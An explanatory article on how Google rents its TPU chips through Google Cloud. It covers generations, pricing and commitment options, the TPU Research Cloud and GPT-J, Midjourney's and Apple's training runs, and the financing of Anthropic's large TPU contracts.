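# Google Cloud TPU: how Google rents its AI chips to outside labs

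## What Google rents and how it charges

A tensor processing unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Google built the first generation for its own services. Since February 2018 it has also rented TPUs to outsiders through Google Cloud, which sells computing by the hour. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure reported nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities (Vahdat, 2026). Customers start from a public price list, except that some researchers get TPU time free, the biggest customers negotiate their own contracts, and a few companies have recently begun to put TPUs in their own data centres.

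Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), parallel chips that come mainly from Nvidia. A GPU can run almost any program that splits into many small pieces, but it has to move a lot of data between its processors and memory. A TPU is much less general. Its core is a matrix multiply unit, a grid of thousands of simple arithmetic circuits known as a systolic array. As Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains, the chip reads data once and passes it from circuit to circuit, adding up results along the way, so it doesn't need to access memory at each step. It also uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough for neural networks and need less circuitry. This design helps a lot with programs that are mostly matrix multiplication, but not much with others.

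Google designed the chip to meet internal demand from products such as voice recognition and translation, according to Vahdat. It showed the first TPU publicly in 2016. That chip could only run existing models, and *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* (Oh, 2018) reports that Google kept it mostly in-house. The version Google put up for rent was the second generation, announced in 2017, which could also train new models.

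### Chips, slices and pods

Google now quotes TPU prices per chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. It wires the chips into pods, the largest groups of same-generation chips that share Google's dedicated chip-to-chip links. A slice is the part of a pod that one customer rents and operates as a single machine.

The links matter because chips that train one model together have to exchange partial results at every step, and a chip costs as much when it is waiting for its neighbours as when it is working. In 2018 the links formed a flat grid, which Saeta (2018) calls a "2-D mesh" in *Cloud TPU now offers preemptible pricing and global availability*. In Ironwood, the seventh generation, they form a three-dimensional torus, according to the *AI inference glossary* from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Each chip in this torus has six neighbours, and the links at each edge of the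 block wrap round to the opposite side, which shortens the longest route between two chips.

When a training job needs more chips than one slice or pod has, Google's Multislice mode can run it on several slices, in the same pod or in different ones, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*. Chips within a slice still communicate over their dedicated links, but traffic between pods uses the slower data-centre network, so a sensible program keeps frequent exchanges inside a slice and sends only occasional ones across. In December 2024 Google stated that 100,000 sixth-generation chips could share one such network, and it now advertises training clusters of up to a million TPUs. Both figures are advertised upper limits, not the size of any named customer's job.

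### From a four-chip board to Ironwood

The "Cloud TPU" that Google offered in February 2018 was much smaller. It was one board with four second-generation chips, 64 GB of memory and a peak speed of 180 teraflops (180 trillion arithmetic operations a second). Google charged $6.50 an hour, billed by the second, and customers also had to rent an ordinary virtual machine to drive the board. Customers had to apply for access.

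The board ran only programs written in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and not all of those. According to Oh, some TensorFlow operations were missing, and customers could not split one model across devices. They also faced restrictions on training recurrent networks (which process a sequence step by step), generative adversarial networks (then the leading way to generate images) and reinforcement-learning models (which learn by trial and error). These gaps affected much of what researchers wanted to train in 2018. Oh saw the beta as a trial run for pods, which Google hoped to rent out later that year.

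Pods took longer to reach customers. They went into beta in May 2019 and became generally available, as a finished product, that December. A second-generation pod connected 64 of the boards, or 256 chips. According to *Cloud TPU pricing*, a Google Cloud price page from that period, anyone could rent a single board by the second, but single boards could not work together on one job. To rent a slice of a pod, a customer needed either a temporary evaluation quota or a commitment of one or three years.

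| Generation | Announced or released | Chips per pod | Availability to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | February 2018 | 256 | Beta in 2018; pods generally available December 2019 |
| v3 | January 2019 | 1,024 | General; pods from December 2019 |
| v4 | By December 2022 | – | General |
| v5e, v5p | v5e by August 2023, v5p by September 2024 | – | Both on the price list of September 2026 |
| Trillium (v6e) | December 2024 | 256 | General since 16 December 2024 |
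| Ironwood (TPU7x) | April 2025 | 9,216 | Preview November 2025; general since 31 March 2026 |
| 8t | April 2026 | 9,600 | "Coming soon" on 14 November 2026 |
| 8i | April 2026 | – | "Coming soon" on 14 November 2026 |
| 8tx, 8i Max | November 2026 | Not published | "Coming soon" on 14 November 2026 |

Google announces new TPUs before customers can rent them. It unveiled Ironwood in April 2025, with a choice of 256 or 9,216 chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Google Cloud's *Cloud Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)* lists the fourth quarter of that year as the target for general availability. Ironwood missed that target by three months, becoming generally available nearly a year after the unveiling. The 8t, for training, and the 8i, for running models, seem to be on a similar schedule.

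The two systems from November 2026 are variants of these. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) describes the 8i Max as a chip for models that must hold very long texts in memory, and the 8tx as a chip for governments and regulated companies, with a sealed-off area in the hardware that protects data while a model works on it. Google had given no prices or shipping dates for either when Tom's Hardware published *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* on 12 November, so Ironwood is still the newest TPU on public offer.

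### Ways to buy

On-demand rental is the simplest arrangement. The customer pays the full price, commits to nothing and can stop at any time.

Interruptible rental is much cheaper, because Google may take the chips back whenever it needs them. Google introduced it for TPUs in June 2018 at a 70% discount, which brought the four-chip board down to $1.95 an hour. It suits jobs that save their progress regularly and can restart from the last saved point. The current version is called "spot", and its price can change as often as once a day, according to Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing*.

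Customers can reserve chips for one or three years. Under the terms on its old price page, Google billed these commitments monthly, even if the customer used nothing. Since May 2025, customers have also been able to reserve TPUs for 1 to 90 days through calendar mode, which shows availability up to 120 days ahead.

With Flex-start, which Google introduced as a preview in March 2025, the customer joins a queue, gets the chips when they become available and can keep them for up to seven days.

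These are the US list prices in dollars per chip-hour:

| | v5e | v5p | Trillium | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | 1.20 | 4.20 | 2.70 | 12.00 |
| Calendar mode | 0.84 | 2.94 | 1.89 | 8.40 |
| One-year commitment | 0.84 | 2.94 | 1.89 | 8.40 |
| Flex-start | 0.60 | 2.10 | 1.35 | 6.00 |
| Three-year commitment | 0.54 | 1.89 | 1.22 | 5.40 |
| Spot | 0.48 | 1.68 | 1.08 | – |

The figures differ in date and quality. The flex-start and calendar prices for the three older chips come from Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* as of 8 September 2026, which included a notice that Google would update both sets of prices in November. The spot prices come from the Chinese-language edition of Google Cloud's spot list, *Spot VM 定價*, as of 31 May 2026. The on-demand and commitment rates for v5e and v5p come from Google Cloud's product page in September 2024.

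The Ironwood column and the remaining Trillium prices come second-hand from *Negotiating Google Cloud When GPU and TPU Capacity Is the Scarce Good*, in which Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises cloud buyers, quoted Google's price list in August 2026. There is some reason to trust them. The price for Trillium on demand in Amsterdam, $2.97, matches the one in heise's *KI-Chips*, a German news report on the Trillium launch. The discounts also follow the same pattern across all four chips: flex-start costs 50% of the on-demand price, calendar mode and a one-year commitment cost 70%, and a three-year commitment costs 45%.

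A three-year commitment costs less per hour than renting through the flex-start queue, but the customer can't stop paying before the term ends. A full Trillium pod of 256 chips costs about $691 an hour on demand and $312 under a three-year commitment. The commitment adds up to roughly $8.2 million, which the customer owes whether the chips are busy or idle. It saves money over on-demand rental only if the customer would otherwise have rented the chips for more than 45% of the hours in those three years. A company serving a popular model around the clock would easily pass that threshold, but a lab that trains in bursts would find it hard to reach. The customer also risks paying until the end of the term for a chip that Google has since replaced.

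TPUs may be unavailable even when Google lists a price for them. In November 2024, Google began letting customers queue requests for TPUs through its web console, partly to deal with what it called stockouts. According to Redress Compliance, the finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent company, described a "supply-constrained environment" in July 2026.

### What a teraflop costs

In 2018, $6.50 an hour rented a board of four chips, or $1.625 per chip-hour. Trillium, which is priced per chip, now costs less than that by flex-start and more on demand. But a Trillium chip does about twenty times as much arithmetic as a 2018 chip, so comparing the hourly prices is of little use to a buyer.

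A fairer measure is the price of one teraflop of peak speed for one hour:

- The 2018 Cloud TPU: $6.50 ÷ 180 teraflops = 3.6 cents.
- Nvidia's P100, a GPU of the same period: $1.46 ÷ 18.7 teraflops = 7.8 cents.
- Trillium on demand: $2.70 ÷ 918 teraflops = 0.29 cents.

The P100 price comes from Google Cloud's *加速器优化型定价*, the Chinese edition of its GPU price list, which still listed the chip at $1.46 an hour on 30 May 2026. The 18.7 teraflops figure is Nvidia's 16-bit rating for the plug-in card, and the Trillium speed, reported by heise, is also for 16-bit arithmetic. Neither the P100 price nor the 2018 TPU price includes the virtual machine. On paper, the first TPU Google rented out cost a little under half as much as the P100 per unit of arithmetic, and Trillium costs about a twelfth as much as that TPU.

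The on-paper comparison can mislead because teraflops count operations regardless of their precision, and shorter numbers are easier to multiply. At 32 bits the P100 reaches only 9.3 teraflops, and its price per teraflop-hour doubles to 15.7 cents. Nobody outside Google could make the same adjustment for the 2018 TPU at launch because, as Oh noted, Google did not specify the number format behind its 180 teraflops.

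How Ironwood's price compares with Trillium's depends on the precision of the arithmetic. At $12.00 an hour and a peak of 4,614 teraflops, Ironwood costs 0.26 cents per teraflop-hour, slightly less than Trillium. But that peak is for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and Ironwood is the first TPU that can calculate with them, as The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* points out. If the speed halves at 16 bits, as it usually does, the price is 0.52 cents, nearly twice Trillium's for the same kind of arithmetic. Customers may still prefer Ironwood for its larger memory or its much bigger pods. SiliconANGLE made a cruder version of the same mistake in its launch coverage, reporting that a full Ironwood pod had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the top-ranked supercomputer, although that ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic.

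Real programs also don't reach peak speed. Saeta gives an example from 2018, when training ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model, on one Cloud TPU took 8.9 hours and cost about $59. Google's engineers then borrowed two changes to the training procedure from a rival entry in a public competition, which cut the time to 3.5 hours and the cost to about $25. The chip, its peak speed and its hourly price stayed the same. For a customer with a particular model to train, the cost of the finished run is more useful than the price per teraflop, which is at best a first estimate of that cost.

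The number in a TPU product name may count cores or chips. The 2018 board was also called "v2-8" because it had eight processor cores, two per chip. Likewise, a v3-256 slice has 256 cores but only 128 chips. Some later names count chips instead, so a v6e-256 slice has 256 chips, which is a full Trillium pod. Ironwood can cause similar confusion because each chip appears to software as two devices, as SemiAnalysis explains. When a chip has two cores or devices, multiplying the per-chip price by their total number gives twice the correct cost.

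### The software a tenant needs

Hourly prices also leave out the work of getting a program to run on a TPU. Every route uses XLA, a compiler that translates a program's mathematics into TPU instructions. XLA analyzes the whole calculation, merges steps where it can and plans memory use in advance. This produces fast code, but it works best when the program repeats the same operations on arrays of the same size. XLA has handled programs whose array sizes keep changing less well, and as late as March 2023 Google's release notes listed support for them in PyTorch as work in progress.

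In 2018 customers could program TPUs only through TensorFlow. Google later added support for JAX, its numerical computing library, which passes calculations to the XLA compiler and lets programmers specify how to spread them over a grid of chips. In June 2021 Google began giving customers direct access to the host machines that TPUs are attached to. Customers, who had previously used the chips over a network, could now log in to the hosts, install any software they wanted and test programs line by line.

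Many companies have to rewrite code to use JAX, since most AI developers outside Google use PyTorch, a library that began at Facebook, but the effort can be worth it. Google says Lightricks, which makes video-editing software, got 40% more training steps a day after moving the code for a 13-billion-parameter video model to JAX. That is a customer story from a sales page, which doesn't include companies that tried the move and gave up.

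PyTorch has run on TPUs since 2020 through an add-on, PyTorch/XLA, which Google declared generally available that August. In 2026 Google also offers TorchTPU, a newer open-source component that is supposed to run ordinary PyTorch programs on TPUs without changing how PyTorch behaves or requiring developers to learn a special programming interface. If it works as Google describes, it removes much of the work of moving from GPUs, at least for standard models, though code that a team has tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips would still need reworking. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, still have separate TPU versions for JAX and PyTorch.

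## Free research grants, Midjourney and Apple

In May 2017, nine months before the paid beta, Google offered researchers free use of a cluster of 1,000 Cloud TPUs (4,000 chips) (Stone, 2017, *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud*). Google later rented out these four-chip boards for $6.50 an hour each, so the cluster would have earned about $57 million a year if paying customers had kept every board busy.

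### The TPU Research Cloud

The programme, which Google has since renamed the TPU Research Cloud, never required applicants to hold a university post, and Stone especially encouraged people with "non-traditional backgrounds" to apply. The main condition was that the results would be public, and companies that wanted TPUs for proprietary work had to join a separate alpha programme. Each grant covered a limited amount of computing time, but researchers could apply again with new projects.

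The terms were much the same in July 2026, according to Google's *FAQ*. Anyone can express interest, and Google sends invitations on a rolling basis. A researcher who accepts gets a temporary TPU quota on their own Google Cloud account. The TPUs are free, but the researcher still pays for a small virtual machine to control them and for storage for the training data. Google calls these costs "generally minimal", which is probably fair compared with the price of the chips. The quota doesn't work with Vertex, Google's managed machine-learning service, so grant holders have to set up and run the machines themselves.

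In return, Google expects grant holders to share their research through papers, open-source code, blog posts or other means. They must also follow Google's AI principles and send detailed feedback on the programme and the chips. The feedback was probably most useful in the early years, when hardly anyone outside Google had written programs for a TPU. Published code still helps Google because working examples make the chips easier for new customers to adopt.

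It is unclear whether newcomers can still join. The application form, Google's *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud*, had stopped accepting responses by 30 May 2026. By August the programme's home page, Google's *TPU Research Cloud*, no longer had the "Apply now" link from an earlier version, but it still offered access to more than 1,000 devices, and the FAQ still had an invitation to sign up. A user-written setup guide, awesomeskills.dev's *TRC TPU all-in-one (AI-delegated edition)*, which its maintainer last checked on 11 June 2026, is written for people who have just received a free quota. Google may have moved applications to another form, or it may be winding down new grants without announcing it. Google also ran a separate call for TPU research and teaching proposals in 2026, which closed on 30 June.

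### GPT-J, a model trained on a grant

GPT-J is an example of what a research group could build with a grant. EleutherAI, which publishes open language models, released it in 2021 as an alternative to GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only as a service. GPT-J has six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and performed about as well as a GPT-3 model of similar size, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021). The TPU Research Cloud provided the computing power, according to the acknowledgments in GPT-J's code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

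The model was trained on 402 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 383,500 steps, or about a million tokens a step, according to EleutherAI's documentation. Training used a v3-256 slice, or 128 chips. It took about five weeks, InfoQ reported.

Renting the same slice would have cost roughly $215,000. The price in this estimate comes from a programming book, Manning's *Appendix C. Using Google Cloud TPUs*, which puts a v3-8 board at nearly $8 an hour. The book appeared after GPT-J, so the estimate assumes that Google charged about the same in 2021 and that a slice cost as much as the equivalent number of single boards:

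- Boards: 256 cores ÷ 8 cores per board = 32.
- Hourly price: 32 × $8 = $256.
- Duration: 5 weeks × 168 hours = 840 hours.
- Total: 840 × $256 = $215,040.

EleutherAI reported a training speed of 151,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 402 billion tokens take about 740 hours, or 31 days, which would bring the bill down to about $189,000. The remaining four days or so of the "five weeks" could be restarts, pauses for testing, or rounding, so the run can't have lost much time to interruptions.

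A paying customer might not have been able to buy only those five weeks. If Google still required one- or three-year commitments for slices in 2021, as it had earlier, the smallest ordinary purchase would have been a year of the slice, at about $2.2 million before any discount. The grant gave EleutherAI access to a slice that a group like it could hardly have bought.

Training GPT-J would cost far less now. The v3-256 slice had a peak speed of 13.4 petaflops, or about 105 teraflops a chip, and the training run used about 40% of that by the simplest measure. A Trillium chip has nearly nine times the peak speed of a v3 chip. If the run reached the same share of Trillium's peak, it would need around 12,300 chip-hours and cost about $33,000 at the on-demand price.

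### Shortages and old code

A quota lets a researcher request TPUs up to some limit, but it doesn't guarantee that any are available. One grant holder, gzhu06, complained in *Availability of TPUv3 for TRC participants* that requests for a v3-256 slice, the size used to train GPT-J, had returned "no capacity" for days after working well for months. The reply on Google's forum was to contact the programme's support staff with a project timeline and objectives. One complaint can't establish how common the problem is, but it shows that a project that needed a large slice could stall while its grant was still valid.

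Moving code to TPUs also takes work. Programmers using Nvidia's chips usually think about which small programs, called kernels, the chip will launch. On a TPU, they have to think about the whole program that the XLA compiler will build. Code that already runs on a TPU can break too. Wang warns in *Mesh-Transformer-JAX*, the code behind GPT-J, that the model needs one particular old version of JAX and that using any other version causes "cryptic xmap errors" (xmap was a JAX feature for spreading a calculation over many chips).

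Once the code works, it can scale well. Wang reports that a single v3-8 board can fine-tune GPT-J (train it further on new text) at about 5,000 tokens a second. In the original training, the 32-board slice averaged about 4,700 tokens a second per board. The two jobs aren't identical, but the figures suggest that spreading the model over 32 boards slowed each board only slightly.

### Midjourney

Midjourney, which generates images from written descriptions, was one of the first well-known companies to train a commercial model on rented TPUs. In March 2023 Google Cloud (2023) announced that Midjourney had chosen it as an infrastructure provider and had used TPUs to train the fourth version of its model. Midjourney had more than 11 million members by then. The announcement did not include the contract's value or duration, or the number of chips used.

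In 2023, TPUs had replaced Nvidia's chips for only part of Midjourney's work. Its founder, David Holz, said in the announcement that the company trained its latest models on v4 TPUs with JAX and ran inference "on huge clusters of GPUs". Inference here means using the finished model to produce the images that members ask for. Google Cloud also supplied those GPUs, which were made by Nvidia.

Many articles claim, on poor evidence, that Midjourney later moved inference to TPUs as well and cut its cost by about 65%. Such a move would matter because a popular service needs chips for inference around the clock.

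Introl, a company that sells data-centre installation services, says in a guide to TPUs that Midjourney's costs fell from $2 million to $700,000 a month. It credits the 65% figure to a 2024 post on a "Midjourney Engineering Blog" and the dollar amounts to an interview that Holz supposedly gave VentureBeat in January 2024. The blog post doesn't turn up in a search. Introl's *Google TPU vs NVIDIA GPU* (2025) gives the starting figure as $2.1 million and instead cites a website called AI News Hub.

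The dates don't fit either. Introl's later article says Midjourney moved to Trillium, which Google made generally available only in December 2024, so an interview from January 2024 could hardly have reported the savings. Introl is also unreliable on other easily checked points. Its first guide lists Trillium at $1.375 an hour on demand, about half of Google's list price. The same guide says Anthropic trains its Claude models only on TPUs, but the later article says it trains them mainly on Nvidia hardware.

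AI Tech Connect's *The Great TPU Migration* reports the same 65% saving for Anthropic, the largest outside user of TPUs, and for Meta, but it notes that the figure comes from secondary reporting and that none of the three companies has disclosed it. No first-hand source for the Midjourney saving has emerged, so it is best treated as a rumour. Midjourney may well have moved some inference to TPUs since 2023, but Holz's statement about GPUs is still the best evidence of where its inference ran.

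Even if the figures were right, they would describe a fairly small customer. At list prices, $700,000 a month rents about 355 Trillium chips on demand, or 790 (about three full pods) under a three-year commitment.

### Apple's training runs

Apple has explained much more clearly how it used TPUs. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in its phones and computers, uses a small language model on the device and a larger one on Apple's servers. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2024) describes the first pair, and Apple (2025) describes their successors.

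| Model | TPU generation | Chips | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server model, 2024 | v4 | 8,192 | 8 of 1,024 |
| On-device model, 2024 | v5p | 2,048 | 1 of 2,048 |
| Server model, 2025 | v5p | 8,192 | 4 of 2,048 |

Tom's Hardware's *Apple skips Nvidia's GPUs for its AI models* quotes the passage from Apple's paper on how the chips were arranged for the 2024 server model. NBC Chicago reported the figures for the on-device model. Apple's 2025 account of pre-training gives no chip count for the newer on-device model.

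The 2025 server model was trained on 13.4 trillion tokens, 33 times as many as GPT-J, and used 64 times as many chips. That run used twice as many chips as Google had set aside for the whole research programme in 2017.

The on-device model, with about three billion parameters, fitted comfortably in one slice. The server models needed several, so Apple had to divide the work so that little data crossed the slower network between slices.

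Its solution in 2025 was to use only data parallelism across slices. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, work out the changes to its parameters that would improve the predictions (together called the gradient), and then make those changes. With data parallelism, each slice keeps a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The slices then average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. They have to exchange data roughly once a step, however many layers the model has.

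A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients would produce 200 gigabytes of gradients per slice at each step. Divided among 2,048 chips, that is about 0.1 gigabytes each, which a slower network can handle if the step is long enough.

Inside each slice, Apple used two methods that need much more communication. In fully sharded data parallelism, each chip permanently stores only a fraction of the model and fetches other parts as the calculation reaches them. Track parallelism, which Apple developed, splits the model into several smaller networks, or tracks, that run side by side. Tensor parallelism, the usual way to split a layer over several chips, makes the chips synchronise twice per layer. Apple's tracks synchronise only once per block of layers, so a four-layer block needs one synchronisation instead of eight.

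This approach works only if each slice has enough memory for the whole model and its training data structures, and the batch is large enough to keep every slice busy. Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *AXLearn* that when they enlarged the workload as they added TPUs, Apple's training software sped up almost in proportion. But a model with 150 billion parameters used less of the chips' peak speed on 32,768 chips, because the team had to limit the batch size for the model to learn well, which left less work for each chip.

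Failures are the other difficulty. The slices have to synchronize on every update, so one broken chip or machine can hold up thousands of others. AXLearn is built to tolerate faults, and Apple reports that the 2025 run maintained 93% "good output". That appears to mean the share of the run that contributed to the finished model, with the other 7% going to failures and recovery. The 40% for GPT-J instead compares the speed of the arithmetic with the chip's peak, so a run could have very little downtime and still score low on that measure.

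At v5p list prices, 8,192 chips cost between $15,500 an hour under a three-year commitment and $34,400 an hour on demand, so the lost 7% of training time would cost roughly $1,100 to $2,400 per hour of training. Apple probably negotiated a lower price.

### How far Apple depends on TPUs

Tom's Hardware presented the 2024 paper as Apple skipping Nvidia, which is accurate for the training of these models but is little evidence about Apple's other work. AXLearn also runs on GPUs and on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, because it uses XLA, which compiles the same program for different hardware. Apple can therefore change suppliers more easily than a company whose code depends on one chip, though it would still have to tune its programs for the new chip.

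Apple designed the small finished model to run on its own chips in phones and computers, and the large one to run on Private Cloud Compute, its own server platform. Like Midjourney in 2023, it rented TPUs to create its models but not to serve them to users. The software for serving models on TPUs was still uneven at the time. Lee and colleagues ran Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, on TPUs with both AXLearn and the serving program vLLM. AXLearn produced the first token up to 500 times faster than vLLM, even though AXLearn is mainly a training tool. A gap that large suggests that the TPU version of vLLM they tested was immature, so the result is a poor guide to how well TPUs can run models.

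The 2025 figures describe training that Apple had finished by that summer, so they don't show how many TPUs it rents in 2026. Apple's use of Google's Gemini models doesn't show this either, because Google trains Gemini and Apple can use the models without renting TPUs for its own training run.

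## Anthropic's contracts for TPU capacity

Anthropic, the maker of Claude and the largest known outside user of TPUs, began renting them from Google Cloud in 2023. It has since agreed to lease complete TPU systems installed in data centres. Its suppliers have also bought its shares and offered it credit.

### From cloud customer to leaseholder

In February 2023 Anthropic chose Google Cloud as a provider, and Google planned TPU and GPU clusters for it. According to press reports, Google first invested about $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%. Later that year it agreed to invest up to $2 billion. Google also began selling Claude to businesses through its Vertex AI platform (Google Cloud, 2025). Google has therefore been Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and sales channel almost from the start, while its own Gemini models compete with Claude.

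The two companies announced a much larger agreement in October 2025. The deal, worth "tens of billions of dollars", would give Anthropic access to up to one million TPUs and bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. A gigawatt spread over a million chips is one kilowatt per chip, which presumably includes a share of the cooling and networking.

The million chips were an upper limit, and the dollar figure was too vague to calculate a price per chip from. At Ironwood's list price under a three-year commitment, $5.40 an hour, a million chips would cost about $47 billion a year. Unless the agreement was very short, Anthropic must have negotiated a much lower price, or expected to use fewer or older chips much of the time.

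The next agreement, in April 2026, added Broadcom, a US chip company. Broadcom helps Google design TPUs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity starting in 2027. Part of it will come as Google Cloud services and part as TPUs supplied through Broadcom, according to Google Cloud (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) put the Broadcom part at about 3.5 gigawatts.

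Few of the financial terms were public until Anthropic released the prospectus for its share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2, 10 and 17 November. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share, above the range of $70 to $78 in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

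### What Anthropic has promised to pay

| Obligation | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud services | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Signed minimum |
| TPU systems through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five years, in the one lease with a reported length | Signed leases |
| Further TPU capacity | $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Anthropic's estimate |

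The Google Cloud minimum was $114.5 billion in the first filing. A week later it was $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the same figure from the 10 November amendment.

If Anthropic spends less than this minimum, it must pay the difference, called a true-up, subject to some adjustments. For example, if it had spent $100 billion by July 2033, it would owe roughly another $21.3 billion. Anthropic can end the contract only if Google seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

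The contract runs for 88 months, so the minimum averages $1.38 billion a month, or about $16.5 billion a year. Actual payments may be very uneven, because Google still has to build and deliver much of the capacity.

The $161.2 billion for TPU systems comes from the October filing, as described in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). An earlier Reuters report carried by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, gave $125.2 billion for a five-year lease of TPU capacity. The larger figure may include additional leases, or Anthropic may have expanded the first one.

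The last item in the table is Anthropic's commitment to buy more TPU capacity from several providers, including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The amount Anthropic will pay is less certain than for the other items because it depends on pricing, how much capacity arrives and whether certain deployment conditions are met. Anthropic left its estimate of this amount out of the prospectus's table of contractual obligations.

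Added together, the three amounts come to between $407 billion and $433 billion, so it is tempting to say that Anthropic has ordered "$400 billion of TPUs". That would be misleading:

- Anthropic does not disclose how much of the Google Cloud minimum is for TPUs. Google Cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs and sells storage, networking and other services. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, describes the contract as a hosting deal, so part of the money may pay for housing and running hardware that Anthropic leases through Broadcom.
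- The total mixes a minimum, a set of leases and an estimate. Anthropic could spend more than the minimum, and the estimate could turn out too high or too low.

Zinner had cited a report of a $200 billion Google Cloud commitment over five years. The minimum in the prospectus is smaller and spans a longer period, but the two figures may cover different agreements.

Anthropic's TPU commitments are harder to leave than some of its contracts for Nvidia chips. Its Google Cloud contract has no cancellation clause like the one in its deal with SpaceXAI, under which Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity. From early 2027, either side can cancel the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice.

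Long commitments bring lower prices. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, and it said such compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. That spending was a main reason for its $567 million operating loss that quarter.

### How the TPU systems are financed

#### Broadcom's notes

Each quarter, an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom fees for leased equipment. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of cash for these fees. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period, and that each quarter's interest is added to the debt.

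If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with these notes, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years at 9% interest, or $1.90 billion at 13%. The notes let Anthropic use the chips before paying the rent in cash, but at a high price. They can also convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another financing partner to take them. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes until the offering was complete.

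According to KSL, Anthropic warned that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due at once and also limit its use of the notes to pay them.

#### Companies that buy the chips

Outside investors are paying for other TPU systems through special-purpose vehicles, companies set up for a single transaction. Each vehicle borrows money to buy the systems, leases them to Anthropic and repays the lenders from the rent. Anthropic avoids paying for the hardware upfront, and the lenders have a claim on the chips if Anthropic stops paying rent.

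In June 2026 Broadcom (2026) announced the first of these transactions, worth $35 billion and covering more than a gigawatt of capacity. The investment firm Apollo led it, in partnership with another, Blackstone. Broadcom stood behind most of the debt. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported three layers:

- $6 billion with Broadcom's backing, at one percentage point above US Treasury rates.
- $24 billion with Broadcom's backing, at 5.75%.
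- $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, at 8.5%.

Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put the guaranteed part slightly lower, at $29 billion. The gap between 5.75% and 8.5% gives a rough idea of what Broadcom's support is worth, though the lenders without that support are probably also repaid after the others.

Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a second, larger transaction, in which a vehicle will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom is supporting the equipment's "residual value", which normally means what it is still worth when a lease ends, up to the amount of the debt that must be repaid first. If newer chips make these TPUs nearly worthless, Broadcom could bear much of the loss.

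Adding these $98 billion of transactions to the $161.2 billion of leases could count the same systems twice, because the vehicles buy hardware and recover the money through Anthropic's rent. The first vehicle paid at most $35 billion per gigawatt. At that price, 3.5 gigawatts of similar systems would cost up to about $120 billion, so leases of $161.2 billion look plausible once interest and other charges are included.

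#### Google's investment

Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. According to Zinner, Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030 if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute contracts with other companies. It had drawn none of this by 30 June. Rijo's report on the exhibits puts the funding that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Zinner's account.

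Google also had an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, and using it would reduce the further funding by up to $10 billion. Google bought shares at that time in a $26.0 billion private sale to seven companies, including Broadcom and Nvidia. Anthropic did not publish how much each company bought. The agreements cap Google's ownership at 14.99%, although Google can waive the cap.

### Are the suppliers paying for their own sales?

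Critics on Wall Street object that the financing is circular. Google and Broadcom give Anthropic money or credit, Anthropic spends it on TPUs, and the suppliers record sales that look like independent demand but that they partly funded. KSL quotes Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co, who worries that so much financing depends on two companies earning enough revenue. Anthropic disclosed "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom being both its hardware supplier and its financier.

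Money from suppliers could cover part of Anthropic's commitments. Broadcom's notes could cover about 26% of the $161.2 billion in leases. Google's $10 billion purchase and the further $20 billion would equal about 25% of the Google Cloud minimum. Anthropic would have to find the rest elsewhere, and it may never receive some of the supplier money.

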